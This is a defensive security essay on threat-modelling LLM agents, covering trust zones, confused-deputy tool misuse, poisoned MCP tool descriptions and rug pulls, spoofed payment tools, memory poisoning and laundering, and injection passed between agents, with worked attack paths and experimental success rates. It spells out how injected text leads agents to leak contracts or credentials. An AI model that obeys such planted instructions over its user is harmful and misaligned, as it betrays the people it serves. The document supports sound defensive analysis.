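Document retrieval is harder to divide into zones. In Schneider's example of a company knowledge assistant, the retrieved documents are in Zone 1 and the retriever is in Zone 3. The retriever is a tool because it runs a query, and its choice of passages can itself be a weakness. Schneider cites research in which attacks that planted five documents among millions had success rates above 90% against simple retrievers. More elaborate retrieval reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

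Data also doesn't move through this system in the order the zones are numbered. The user's question arrives in Zone 1, the retriever runs in Zone 3, and the passage it finds becomes new input in Zone 1 before the model reads it in Zone 2. If the system keeps a copy for later questions, the passage also enters Zone 4. The same unchanged text can therefore appear in four zones. An analyst who lists the document only under "tools" will check the retriever's permissions but may never ask who wrote the document.

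The planner is the hardest case because it holds the employee's request, the developer's instructions and a stranger's mail at the same time. Its label differs between published designs. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" and advises operators to assume it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposal for an operating system for agents, puts the reasoning engine, its context and its memory in a "protected" core.

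"Protected" is a design goal, much like a target security level in IEC 62443, and *AgentKernel* acknowledges that most current agent software leaves the crossings into the core unguarded. "Untrusted" is what an analyst should assume until somebody has built the guards. A threat model of an existing system needs the "untrusted" label because it has to describe the system as it is.

*PerMIT* (2026) describes a way to stop the mixing by using two models. One can read untrusted memory but has no tools. The other can act, but it receives untrusted content only as an opaque handle, a reference that stands for the text without revealing it. The acting model can read the text only after its release is approved at a confirmation gate.

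This separation brings the planner's zone much closer to a single level of trust, but it makes the assistant less useful. If the acting model cannot read the supplier's reply, it cannot compare the amount in it with the contract, so the user would have to approve the release of an ordinary email. If approvals become routine, users may stop reading what they approve, and unchecked content from strangers will enter the zone again.

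### Trust domains or stages of processing

In his talk, Schneider says that "Zones are trust domains" and that every hand-off between them is a trust boundary. In his blog post, he calls the five zones a "navigation lens" and describes them as zones "in the agent loop", which makes them stages of processing. Components in the same stage do the same kind of work, but they don't necessarily deserve the same level of trust, as they would have to in a trust domain.

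Zone 1 is not a trust domain in this sense, because it contains both the employee's request and the stranger's mail, and the assistant has to act on the request without obeying the mail. If it trusted neither, it could not do its job. *Clawed and Dangerous* avoids this problem by drawing seven boundaries, including one between the user and the agent and another between outside content and the agent. Schneider also recognises in his blog post that input channels differ in trust, and he recommends different trust levels even for documents from inside the company.

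Zone 3 has the same problem because it groups a mail-sending tool run by the company with a ticket tool run by another organisation.

Schneider's instructions also fit the idea of stages better. He asks architects to assign components to zones and also to mark the trust boundaries, which would be unnecessary if the zones were trust domains. In his example of a customer service system with several agents, each agent has its own inputs, planning and tools. He advises separate trust domains for the agent that reads customers' messages and the agent that can change their accounts. That boundary runs between whole agents and cuts across the five zones.

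Stages and domains are easy to confuse because they often coincide. *AgentKernel* divides the agent's work into perception, cognition and execution, and divides its surroundings into an untrusted input world, a protected core and an output world with limited privileges. These stages and domains match almost one to one, but they differ for memory. The agent uses its notes while it reasons, so *AgentKernel* puts memory in the core, but a note that repeats a stranger's mail contains text from the input world.

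The five zones therefore make more sense as stages, each with a warning about how far to trust what it contains. Most agents have similar stages, so a team can place its components before deciding whom to trust, and the map will probably look familiar to another team.

But the architect then can't assume that flows inside a zone are safe, as the healthcare study did for flows inside its boundaries. A stranger's text might move from the current conversation into a long-term note without leaving Zone 4, and then influence later sessions. Boundary B1 in the audit by Zhang and colleagues is a useful model because it applies the same test to text entering the prompt and text entering memory.

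The architect also has to add levels of trust inside the zones. For the company assistant, Zone 1 needs at least four groups: the employee's requests, documents written by staff, mail from outside, and text from the ticket server's operator. Text should keep its group's label when the planner copies it into a note or a ticket. Otherwise the assistant can save a sentence from outside mail in Zone 4 and, a week later, treat it as its own note.

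## Tool access: whose authority an agent uses

An agent can do harm only through its answers and its tools. A stranger's text may influence which tool the model chooses and what values it fills in. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) therefore draws the trust boundary between the model and everything that carries out its calls. The harness and tools are inside the boundary, while the model is outside it as an "untrusted parser and planner" of text that attackers may have written. The receiving service can usually check which credential came with a call, but the credential doesn't show whose instructions led to it.

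### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988) described this problem in *The Confused Deputy*. His "nearly true story" is about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler stored in a system directory. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

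The company's billing records were in that directory too. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

The compiler used its own right to change the billing file to carry out a request from the customer, who had no such right. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own permission for the directory, and had no way to specify which to use for a particular file.

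Simple checks did not solve the problem. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer could then direct output only to a file for which he held a capability. Hardy's employer built an operating system on this idea, so he was not a neutral judge of it, but his diagnosis of the problem doesn't depend on his solution.

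The company assistant can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing it to forward a contract. The assistant acts with the credentials of the employee, who has a right to the contract, so it can send the contract to a stranger who doesn't.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that the malicious request arrives inside content instead of as an explicit command. This makes the agent harder to secure than the compiler, because Tymshare's programmers could have examined every place where the compiler wrote a file, but nobody can list every text that might lead an agent to send mail.

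Recent papers use the term for two different failures. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it when an agent uses its own permission to access a resource for a user who lacks permission. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrative access to the personnel database answers. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses it when injected content causes an agent to use its legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose.

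Giving the assistant only the employee's own permissions stops the salary request but not the stranger's email, because the employee is allowed to read the contract and send mail. Running an agent with its user's credentials is good practice, but it doesn't prevent the attack that matters most for an agent that reads outside text.

### Permission per tool and permission per task

The simplest way to limit an agent is to choose which tools it can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating and contrasts it with checking each call and its values. He audited public code from three sets of software for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three limited the available tools, but none had a default check that would reliably block a call with unauthorised values. They could reject a badly formatted account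 number, but not a correctly formatted one that belonged to an attacker.

In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's checking program blocked the same call, though he worked alone and was promoting his own program. Developers can add such checks to all three products, but the audit shows that they have to do so themselves.

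Even a check on every call may not be enough. Suppose a supplier asks about a delivery date, and the employee tells the assistant to reply. The supplier's email also contains a hidden instruction to include the highest price the company would pay in its current tender. The planner makes three calls:

| Call | Why the check permits it |
|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for the supplier's message | It is the employee's own mailbox |
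| Search the documents and retrieve the tender file | The employee works on the tender |
| Send a reply to the supplier | The supplier is on the list of permitted recipients |

Each tool and value is acceptable on its own, but together the calls reveal the company's negotiating limit to the supplier. Surapani and colleagues give a shorter example, in which an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. They conclude that checks must also consider earlier steps.

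With per-task permissions, the employee's request would determine what the assistant can access. To answer a question about delivery, it needs to read the supplier's message and the order record and send one reply, so it would have no access to the tender file, even though the employee could open it. Surapani and colleagues would restrict which tools the assistant sees, check whether the current step needs a tool, and limit which objects and recipients the tool may use and how much of its output returns to the model. These permissions should also end with the task, because a credential can otherwise remain valid after the work is finished.

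The hard part is turning a request into permissions. People phrase requests loosely, so a general assistant would probably need a model to interpret them. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could result in a request for too much access. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy that comes from a model's output, even indirectly. His rule suits a payment agent with a short list of approved accounts, but a general assistant gets requests that nobody planned for.

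One compromise is to set the permissions from the employee's request alone, before the planner reads any outside text, so that a stranger's email can't widen them. This fails when the employee says "do what Anna asks in her mail", because Anna's message then defines the task.

Some tasks also need the risky combination. If the employee asks the assistant to send the supplier a summary of the tender, the assistant needs both the file and the mail tool. The system then has to control which parts of the file may go into the message. Capabilities would help by giving the planner access to one file and one recipient instead of the whole document store and mail service. However, Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this approach from the user to the final tool.

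### A tool server with access to credentials

In Schneider's MCP scenario, the agent helps a software developer read code, start builds and deploy services. The attacker wants the developer's credentials in order to publish code with a hidden backdoor under her identity. The attack has four steps:

1. The developer installs an MCP server that appears to support a popular package manager.
2. The server sends its tool descriptions, and one contains a hidden instruction to collect credentials.
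3. The developer asks about her project's dependencies. The planner has read the description and follows the instruction.
4. The credentials reach the attacker, and the tool also returns the correct answer, so the developer notices nothing.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP clients, the parts of applications that connect to servers and pass tool descriptions to the model. Five did not scan the descriptions for malicious instructions. Some clients asked users to approve each tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to see all the values in the call, so their approval is weak protection.

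The scenario combines two ways to steal the credentials. In his blog post, Schneider assumes that the server itself can reach them. A server that runs on the developer's machine with her permissions could read the files and send them out without a hidden instruction, which would make the attack ordinary malware.

In the version from Schneider's talk, the tool's description contains an instruction for the planner to read the project's secret files and pass their contents to the tool as input. Here the planner is the confused deputy, and the server needs no access to the files.

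The two routes need different defences. Schneider recommends running each server in isolation with minimal privileges, which stops the server from reading the files directly but not from receiving them from the planner in a normal tool call. To prevent that, the harness has to keep the planner away from credential files or check what it sends to each tool. If the attacker hosts the server, the tool call itself delivers the data to the attacker, so blocking later network traffic is too late.

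### Poisoned descriptions and tools that change

A careful reviewer could catch a poisoned tool description because it is already malicious when the developer approves it. In what security researchers call a rug pull, the tool changes after approval, so it can pass even a careful review. *ETDI* (2025) notes that MCP clients typically don't recheck the complete definition on later calls, so nothing prompts the user to reconsider the approval.

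When a tool is approved, the client computes a fingerprint from the tool's description and input format. The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short value that in practice changes with any edit to that text. The client checks it again before each call.

*MCP-38* (2026) lists several kinds of change, and the hash detects only those that alter the definition:

| Problem | Does the hash detect it? | Other defence |
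|---|---|---|
| The description was malicious from the start | No, the client has stored the hash of a bad text | Review before approval |
| The operator rewrites the description or input format | Yes | A new review |
| The operator changes the code but not the definition | No | Isolation; limits on credentials and network access |
| A software library inside the tool becomes malicious | No | The same limits; checks on the library |
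| The server moves to another host with the same definition | No, unless the client also records the address | A fixed server address |
| The tool returns a hidden instruction in its results | No | Treating results as untrusted input |

The postmark-mcp package belongs in the third row if its description stayed the same, because the leak was in the code.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change, using all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, about 41% had changed silently, for example by rewriting the general description but keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's remote address had moved to a different host under the same registry name.

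Most of these changes are probably ordinary maintenance. If tool definitions change as often, hash alerts could make approval routine. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so Kraishan could not measure how often they changed, and a client must keep its own record to compare them.

### A payment service that trusts the channel

A hash also doesn't help if the planner calls the wrong tool. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets shopping agents buy things for users. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorised. A credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues the payment credential.

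In the demonstration, a camera store and its largest competitor use the same payments platform. Shopping agents, merchants and the credential provider reach their tools through a shared MCP layer, and the competitor runs one of the tool servers on it.

The competitor registers a price-quote tool whose name closely resembles the official one. The shopping agent searches for tools across all the connected servers, and nothing ties the official name to one server, so some requests go to the competitor. The competitor's tool returns correct quotes, so nobody notices that the competitor is also receiving the live transaction identifiers, amounts, and reference to the credential provider contained in the requests.

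The competitor then calls the credential provider's tools with one of those identifiers. The provider accepts or rejects each call based on the channel it arrives on, without checking the caller's role. A merchant's channel looks legitimate, so the provider carries out operations that merchants should not control. This makes the provider a confused deputy, even though the attack uses no hidden instruction.

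The attack needs both weaknesses. The similar name leaks information but gives the competitor no authority, and the role confusion is of little use without a live transaction identifier. The log doesn't reveal the attack, because it records every call as coming from the platform.

Aviv and colleagues recommend tying each tool to one server for the whole session and rejecting confusable names. They also recommend that callers sign each call with their identity, role and transaction identifier. They tested the attack on a system they built themselves because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. The demonstration shows that the protocol allows this design and that the design is unsafe, but not that any company uses it.

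### What a STRIDE entry would name

STRIDE has categories for most of the individual weaknesses in these cases, but the harm depends on how they combine:

| Case | What STRIDE entries would name | What needs the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Tender file | Elevation of privilege at the planner; the disclosure checks on the file and the mail tool both pass | Text from this file reaches this recipient |
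| MCP server | Tampering with the description or code; elevation of privilege at the planner; disclosure of credentials | A tool for checking dependencies can obtain credentials that it never needs |
| Payments | Spoofing of the tool and of the caller's role; disclosure of the identifier; elevation of privilege at the provider; repudiation because of the log | The leaked identifier makes the role confusion useful |

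Huang and colleagues applied STRIDE to MCP and listed 57 threats. They considered poisoned tool descriptions the most serious client-side threat, so analysts using STRIDE can find that part of the MCP case.

The payments case is easier to underestimate. An analyst might rate the similar name as minor because it leaks only identifiers, and the role confusion as minor because an attacker would need a live identifier. The analyst would then be rating each weakness as if the other did not exist. Aviv and colleagues built their threat list with MAESTRO and also compared it with the output of an automated STRIDE tool. Their list, too, has separate entries for the two weaknesses, which they connected only when they worked out the attack.

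## Data flow through memory and between agents

The tender attack used only data flows that the architect had drawn and permitted. A data-flow diagram shows that a message passes from the mailbox to the planner, but not whether the message will change what the planner does next. This omission rarely matters in ordinary software, because programmers decide in advance what each piece of data can affect. A wrong salary in a payroll database leads to a wrong payslip, but it won't make a correctly written payroll program send the payslip to a stranger.

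An agent's programmers can't set such limits for text. "We deliver on Tuesday" and "please copy our archive on all contracts from now on" travel along the same arrow in the same format, but only the second could change who receives the company's contracts next month. Schneider uses the term "semantic state accumulation" for meaning that persists from one step to the next, and suggests asking whether future reasoning depends on text that an attacker controls. To answer that, architects need to know who could have written each text as well as which arrows it travels along.

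### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where a piece of text came from. If the harness labels each text on arrival, then before the assistant sends a message, a program can check whether the recipient's address came from outside mail.

When the system combines texts, it needs a rule for labelling the result. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, rank sources in six levels of authority, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. For a claim q in a memory m, their rule is:

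auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o supports q }

Here auth is the level of authority, and each o is something the agent observed, such as an email or a request. A claim therefore has no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. Suppose one note records that the employee prefers German and that a supplier has a new address. The language preference keeps the employee's authority, but the address gets only the authority of outside mail, even if a trusted search tool fetched the mail. Its level can rise only if the platform records the user's confirmation for the specific action and target.

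Summaries make this rule hard to follow. A model reads the labelled texts and writes a new one, and nothing in the new sentence shows which source it came from:

| Stage | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An email arrives | "Please copy our archive on all contracts." | Outside mail |
| The model summarises the session | "The user copies the supplier's archive on all contracts." | None, or "assistant's note" |
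| A later session reads the summary | The same sentence | Apparently the user's own habit |

Xu and colleagues call this memory provenance laundering. The summary contains no suspicious wording, so a filter has little to detect. They had language models write memories from a mixture of trusted and outside text, with instructions to be helpful but not to track sources. In their invented cases, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to an unauthorised action 93.3% of the time. A filter for prompt injections didn't reduce that figure. A broader content filter reduced it to 20% but blocked half of the legitimate actions, and it had no effect on cases designed to evade it.

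In test cases derived from AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing attacks on agents, fewer attacks led to an action. But at least 95.8% of the memories still presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The models that wrote the memories were small, and their instructions left out sources, so these figures show what can happen with a careless design but don't measure how often commercial assistants fail.

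Xu and colleagues keep the labels in separate fields that the model can't edit, and a program checks them before any risky action. Asking the model to copy the labels into its summary is not enough, because an attacker can write "confirmed by the user" in an email. In their tests, no unauthorised high-risk action passed the check. This result follows almost directly from the rule when every label is correct, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels break the protection.

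An assistant can lose labels even without long-term memory. When a session grows too long for the model's input, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traces attacks through such summaries to harmful actions by released coding agents. It points out that a memory manager chooses what to store, which gives developers a place to put a check, whereas compaction has to process everything in the window. Turning off the company assistant's notes would therefore not solve the whole problem.

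### One note in two sessions

Suppose that on Tuesday the employee asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's emails. An attacker has sent a message that appears to come from the supplier and asks for copies of all contracts to be sent to a new archive address. The planner includes the request in its summary and saves a note about it. The session ends, and the harness discards the conversation.

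The following Monday, the employee asks the assistant to send the supplier a signed contract. The harness searches the notes, finds the one about contracts and adds it to the planner's input. The planner then sends the contract to the supplier and a copy to the attacker, even though it has not opened the mailbox that day and the attacker has done nothing since Tuesday.

The data-flow diagram has one arrow from the planner to the notes and one back, both inside the company and apparently harmless. It doesn't show that the planner is working on a different request when it reads the note, possibly with different tools or for a different user. Schneider says in his talk that the reach of an attack "now has a time axis".

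An architect can show this by drawing the planner twice, once for each session, with the notes between the two copies. The drawing shows the path from Tuesday's mailbox to Monday's outgoing mail and the missing check where Monday's planner reads the note. It also shows that the log must record which session wrote each note and which later sessions read it. Otherwise investigators can't connect Monday's leak to Tuesday's message.

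### Experiments on memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious content in an agent's memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) divide a successful attack into three stages, in which the system writes the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation, and acts on it. The attacker in their experiments controls only a document that the assistant reads, and has no access to the memory store or the later conversation.

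They tested six models on 700 pairs of a realistic document and a false memory to plant. In 500 pairs the memory was meant to change how the assistant talks to the user, and in 200 it was meant to change the actions of an agent. The table gives results for the action cases in three of the six models:

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the false memory with its own memory tool | 91.5% | 6.5% | 88.5% |
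| The system retrieves the memory for a related request | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| The system retrieves the memory for an unrelated request | 13% | 14% | 15% |
| The retrieved memory affects the agent's actions on a related request | 79% | 60% | 80% |

Across six models, between 3% and 66% of the attacks on agents succeeded from start to finish when the later request was related to the false memory, compared with at most 5% when it was unrelated. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask about, which isn't hard if the target is a company that regularly sends contracts.

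Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly by not saving the false memories. In tests of the later stages, which began with false memories already in the store, the model acted on them more than half the time. A company that switches to a more resistant model but keeps its old memory store may therefore still be at risk from false memories in it.

GPT-5.5 also wrote far fewer false memories when the researchers changed the harness to present documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's assistants do. Warnings in the model's standing instructions were less dependable. One carefully tuned warning reduced the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false memories about conversations to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% after the attack was adapted to the warning.

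Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but is weak evidence of how common it is.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a poisoned memory over many sessions. They built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, with up to 60 sessions each. In each sequence, they added a malicious instruction to one tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They counted only harm in later sessions, which the instruction could reach only through memory.

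Yang and colleagues found that all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the malicious instruction to the memory system raised the success rate by about 2% to 31%. They also distinguish persistence, where the original bad entry stays in memory and the agent keeps retrieving it, from propagation, where the agent acts on the entry and then writes a new one about what it did, which repeats the instruction. Deleting the original entry stops persistence but not propagation, so cleanup also requires finding every later entry that drew on it.

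Memory poisoning results depend heavily on the test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, which reportedly planted its memory more than 95% of the time, was evaluated mostly in idealised settings. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), letting agents write and retrieve memories freely helps them with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

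### Agents that instruct each other

Text can also reach an agent through another agent. Schneider's customer service system has four agents:

| Agent | Normal job | Part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Reads customers' messages and routes them | Receives a hidden instruction and includes it in the context it passes on |
| Knowledge | Looks up documents and past tickets | Adds correct information and forwards the instruction with it |
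| Transaction | Changes accounts and moves money | Treats the request as one that its colleagues have checked, and changes an account |
| Supervisor | Coordinates, approves and keeps the audit log | Records a valid transaction, because every message followed the protocol |

Each agent does its normal job. The triage agent can't change an account itself, but anyone can write to it, and its messages reach the transaction agent, which has the most power. A stranger can therefore instruct the transaction agent through the triage agent. Schneider's scenario is hypothetical, so it shows how such an attack could work but not how often it would.

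Authenticating the messages would not stop the attack, because a digital signature can prove that the triage agent sent a message but not that the instruction in it came from the company rather than a customer. Blocking direct messages from triage to transaction isn't enough, because the instruction can travel through the knowledge agent. Later agents also don't see which checks earlier ones made and may assume that a value is valid, as Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They drew up their list of threats with a language model and had an expert review it, so this too is a plausible mechanism and not an experimental finding.

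Under Schneider's rule, a message between agents deserves no more trust than the sender's least trusted input. The triage agent reads text from anonymous customers, so its messages deserve no more trust than that text. This is stricter than the rule of Xu and colleagues, which applies to each claim separately. The stricter rule makes sense when the receiving agent can't tell which of the sender's inputs led to which sentence.

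The rule also applies along the whole chain. The knowledge agent reads messages from triage, so its own messages are no more trustworthy than those from triage. If an agent has long-term memory, its least trustworthy input may be something it read months ago. If the rule is followed strictly, the transaction agent has no message it can act on, so the system can't do its job.

The company therefore needs a controlled way for a request to gain authority. It could let the triage agent pass on only an account number and one of a few request types. A program could then check that the account belongs to the logged-in customer. With no free text, the message could not carry hidden instructions, although a manipulated triage agent could still choose the wrong request type.

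Schneider recommends that a person approve sensitive changes, with the full chain of reasoning in view. The approver should be able to see that a customer asked about a delivery and that the system now proposes to change the account. To keep approval from becoming routine, he suggests stricter scrutiny if people approve more than 95% of requests. A high rate could also mean that nearly all the requests are fine, so the company would need to check a sample first.

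### Testing a session with the lethal trifecta

Tracking labels through every summary and message takes a lot of engineering. A simpler test is to list what each type of session can do and check for the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Schneider applies this test to every type of session an agent runs. If a session has all three, the designer should remove one.

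Testing whole sessions makes sense because the model reads everything in a session together. The company assistant could summarise mail in a session that can't send anything, and send documents in a session that doesn't read new mail. But when the employee asks it to answer a supplier's question about a contract, the same session has to read the supplier's mail, open the contract and send a reply.

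Some of the routes by which data can leave the system are easy to overlook. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) includes loading an image and showing a link for the user to click, because the web address can contain stolen text. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, used an image in this way. In the company assistant, the ticket tool is another such route because it sends text to another organisation's server. A single tool can provide all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can write, read private code and publish changes.

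The trifecta covers only data theft, a limit Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). In the customer service attack, the transaction agent can change an account without sending any data outside, so it passes the trifecta test.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to cover such cases. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

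- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three without starting a new session should not act autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant can read mail only from trustworthy senders, work without private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Restricting the senders seems the weakest, since a trustworthy colleague can forward a stranger's message.

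The properties can also change during a session. An agent might browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains that access. The untrusted text from the web is still in its input, but the agent can no longer send out what it reads.

Willison welcomed the rule but later objected that it treats an agent as safe if it combines untrusted input with the ability to change state but has no private data. For example, a stranger might cause such an agent to post a false notice on the company's public website. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences. It could also reply that the website is a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties. Two architects could then reach different answers for the same agent, depending on what they count as sensitive.

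Both tests can miss data carried through memory. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, but saved notes carry text from the old session into the new one. In the contract example, if the assistant can't send mail on Tuesday and can't read the mailbox on Monday, each session appears to pass both tests, but the contract still reaches the attacker. To catch this, the architect has to treat the notes as untrusted content unless reliable labels show otherwise. Meta doesn't specify whether saving a note counts as changing state. If it does, Tuesday's session already has all three properties and needs supervision.

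A similar gap appears between agents. If the architect treats messages from the other agents as trusted, the transaction agent seems to have only properties B and C. Under the worst-input rule, it also has property A.

| Attack | Does the trifecta catch it? | Does the Rule of Two catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send out a contract | Yes | Yes |
| A customer's message leads to an account change, and no data leaves | No | Yes, if messages from other agents count as untrusted |
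| A stranger's comment makes an agent without private data post a false notice | No | Only if the website counts as a sensitive system |
| A note from one session causes a leak in a later one | Only if notes count as untrusted | Only if notes count as untrusted |
| A stranger's email makes a read-only assistant give the employee false bank details | No | No |

In the bank details case, the employee makes the payment, so the assistant needs no tool that can send data or change anything. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the "lower consequence" results that its rule doesn't address, but the consequence may be serious for a company that pays a large invoice into a thief's account.

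## From zones to attack paths: the procedure and a worked example

The trifecta test and the Rule of Two can miss attacks that pass through saved notes. Finding such an attack requires tracing a text from where it enters the system to where it does harm. Schneider's procedure for doing this has eight steps in three phases. In discovery, a team looks for attack paths. In formalisation, it draws the most dangerous ones as attack trees and chooses controls. In validation, it tries to defeat those controls.

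### The eight steps

| Phase | Step | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1. Map the architecture to the five zones | An architecture diagram | The same diagram with zones, data flows and trust boundaries |
| Discovery | 2. List the entry points in each zone | The zone diagram | Every channel through which an attacker could introduce content |
| Discovery | 3. Walk attack paths across the zones | The entry points | Scenarios, with the controls on each path and what follows if they fail |
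| Formalisation | 4. Build attack trees | The scenarios with the highest risk | Trees that show which steps an attacker needs and where a control could stop him |
| Formalisation | 5. Tag each node with an OWASP risk | The trees | Nodes linked to OWASP's advice on defences |
| Formalisation | 6. Derive controls | The tagged nodes and AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents | A control for each node, and a written reason for any that the standard doesn't require |
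| Validation | 7. Challenge the controls | The controls | Ways around them, and further controls where needed |
| Validation | 8. Check sessions and coverage | The types of session and the whole threat model | Sessions with the lethal trifecta, and parts of the system that nobody has examined |

In step 3, the team invents a concrete scenario for each entry point, such as a hidden instruction in a PDF that the agent will summarise. At each point on the path, the team asks what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what happens if that control fails. Schneider advises teams to understand the whole path before proposing controls.

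Only the highest-risk scenarios reach step 4. The team has to rank the scenarios by impact and likelihood before it has a tree to help estimate likelihood, so it may never closely examine one that seems unlikely at first.

Schneider puts the choice of controls before validation so that the team has something to test. In step 7, the team asks what happens if an attacker bypasses a control, someone misconfigures it, or the attacker knows about it and adapts. Schneider wants at least two independent controls for every high-priority node. This may be more than a team needs, since blocking any one necessary step stops the whole path.

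For the coverage check in step 8, the team goes through MAESTRO's layers and four properties of agents: unpredictable output, autonomy, unclear identity, and communication with other agents. The last doesn't apply to the company assistant.

### Attack goals as stories

Schneider thinks the hardest part of building an attack tree is defining the goal at the top. If a team starts with a goal as vague as "attacker compromises the agent", the rest of the tree will be vague too, and the team will end up listing every control it knows.

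Schneider therefore starts with the unwanted user. In 2014 the software engineering researcher Jane Cleland-Huang proposed that designers describe such a user, a persona non grata, as carefully as they describe the people they want to serve. Schneider extends this to every agent in the system. The team records what each agent can reach, what privileges it has and which trust boundaries it sits on. It then considers two cases, one where the agent goes rogue and one where an outsider turns it against its user. In his experience, teams tend to forget the second case.

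Each goal becomes an "evil user story", modelled on the one-sentence stories that software teams use to record what a customer needs. It names the persona, what the persona wants, and the impact. Here are two for the company assistant:

- As a rival firm, I want the assistant to mail me signed contracts, so that I can undercut the company's next offer.
- As the operator of the ticket server, I want the assistant to copy internal documents into tickets, so that I can sell them.

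The persona shows where the path starts, the wish is the top of the tree, and the impact goes into the risk rating. If nobody can name a persona for a story, Schneider considers the story more of a worry than a threat.

Some of his personas are things, such as a "poisoned content source". Such personas can help a team find attack paths but don't help much in estimating how likely those paths are. In *Attack Trees*, which introduced many readers to the method, Schneier (1999) insists that analysts combine a tree with knowledge of the attacker's skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. A document has none of these attributes, but a rival firm does. The firm can easily email a brochure but would take a much bigger risk by bribing an administrator.

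### A planted document in the company assistant

To apply the procedure to the first story, the team begins with the entry points:

| Zone | Entry points | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input surfaces | Requests, mail, imported documents, the ticket tool's description and results | Someone with a stolen password, any sender, the author of any imported file, the ticket server's operator |
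| 2. Planning and reasoning | The developer's standing instructions | Anyone who can edit them |
| 3. Tool execution | The code and settings of each tool | The ticket server's operator, the company's administrators |
| 4. Memory and state | Notes and summaries from earlier steps | Anyone whose text the planner has copied |
| 5. Inter-agent communication | None | Nobody |

The rival firm can't edit the standing instructions or the tools, but it can write a document. The team walks this path:

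1. The rival sends a brochure on delivery terms, and a member of staff saves it in the document store. Besides useful information, it contains a hidden instruction to send copies of contracts to an archive address (Zone 1).
2. An employee asks the assistant about delivery terms. The document search runs in Zone 3 and returns the planted passage, which becomes input in Zone 1.
3. The planner treats the instruction as a company rule (Zone 2).
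4. It saves a note that contracts also go to the archive (Zone 4).
5. A week later, the same employee asks the assistant to send a signed contract to a customer. The harness retrieves the note from Zone 4, and the planner in Zone 2 adds the archive address.
6. The mail tool sends the contract to the customer and the rival (Zone 3).

The earlier STRIDE pass produced several controls for this path, including limits on who may import files, approval before the assistant saves outside text, and a list of permitted recipients. Walking the path shows that these three controls protect against the same attack, so the team can compare them.

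### The attack tree

In an attack tree, OR connects alternatives and AND connects steps that are all required. In Schneier's example of a safe, a thief can pick the lock or cut the safe open. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen to the owner and get the owner to say it.

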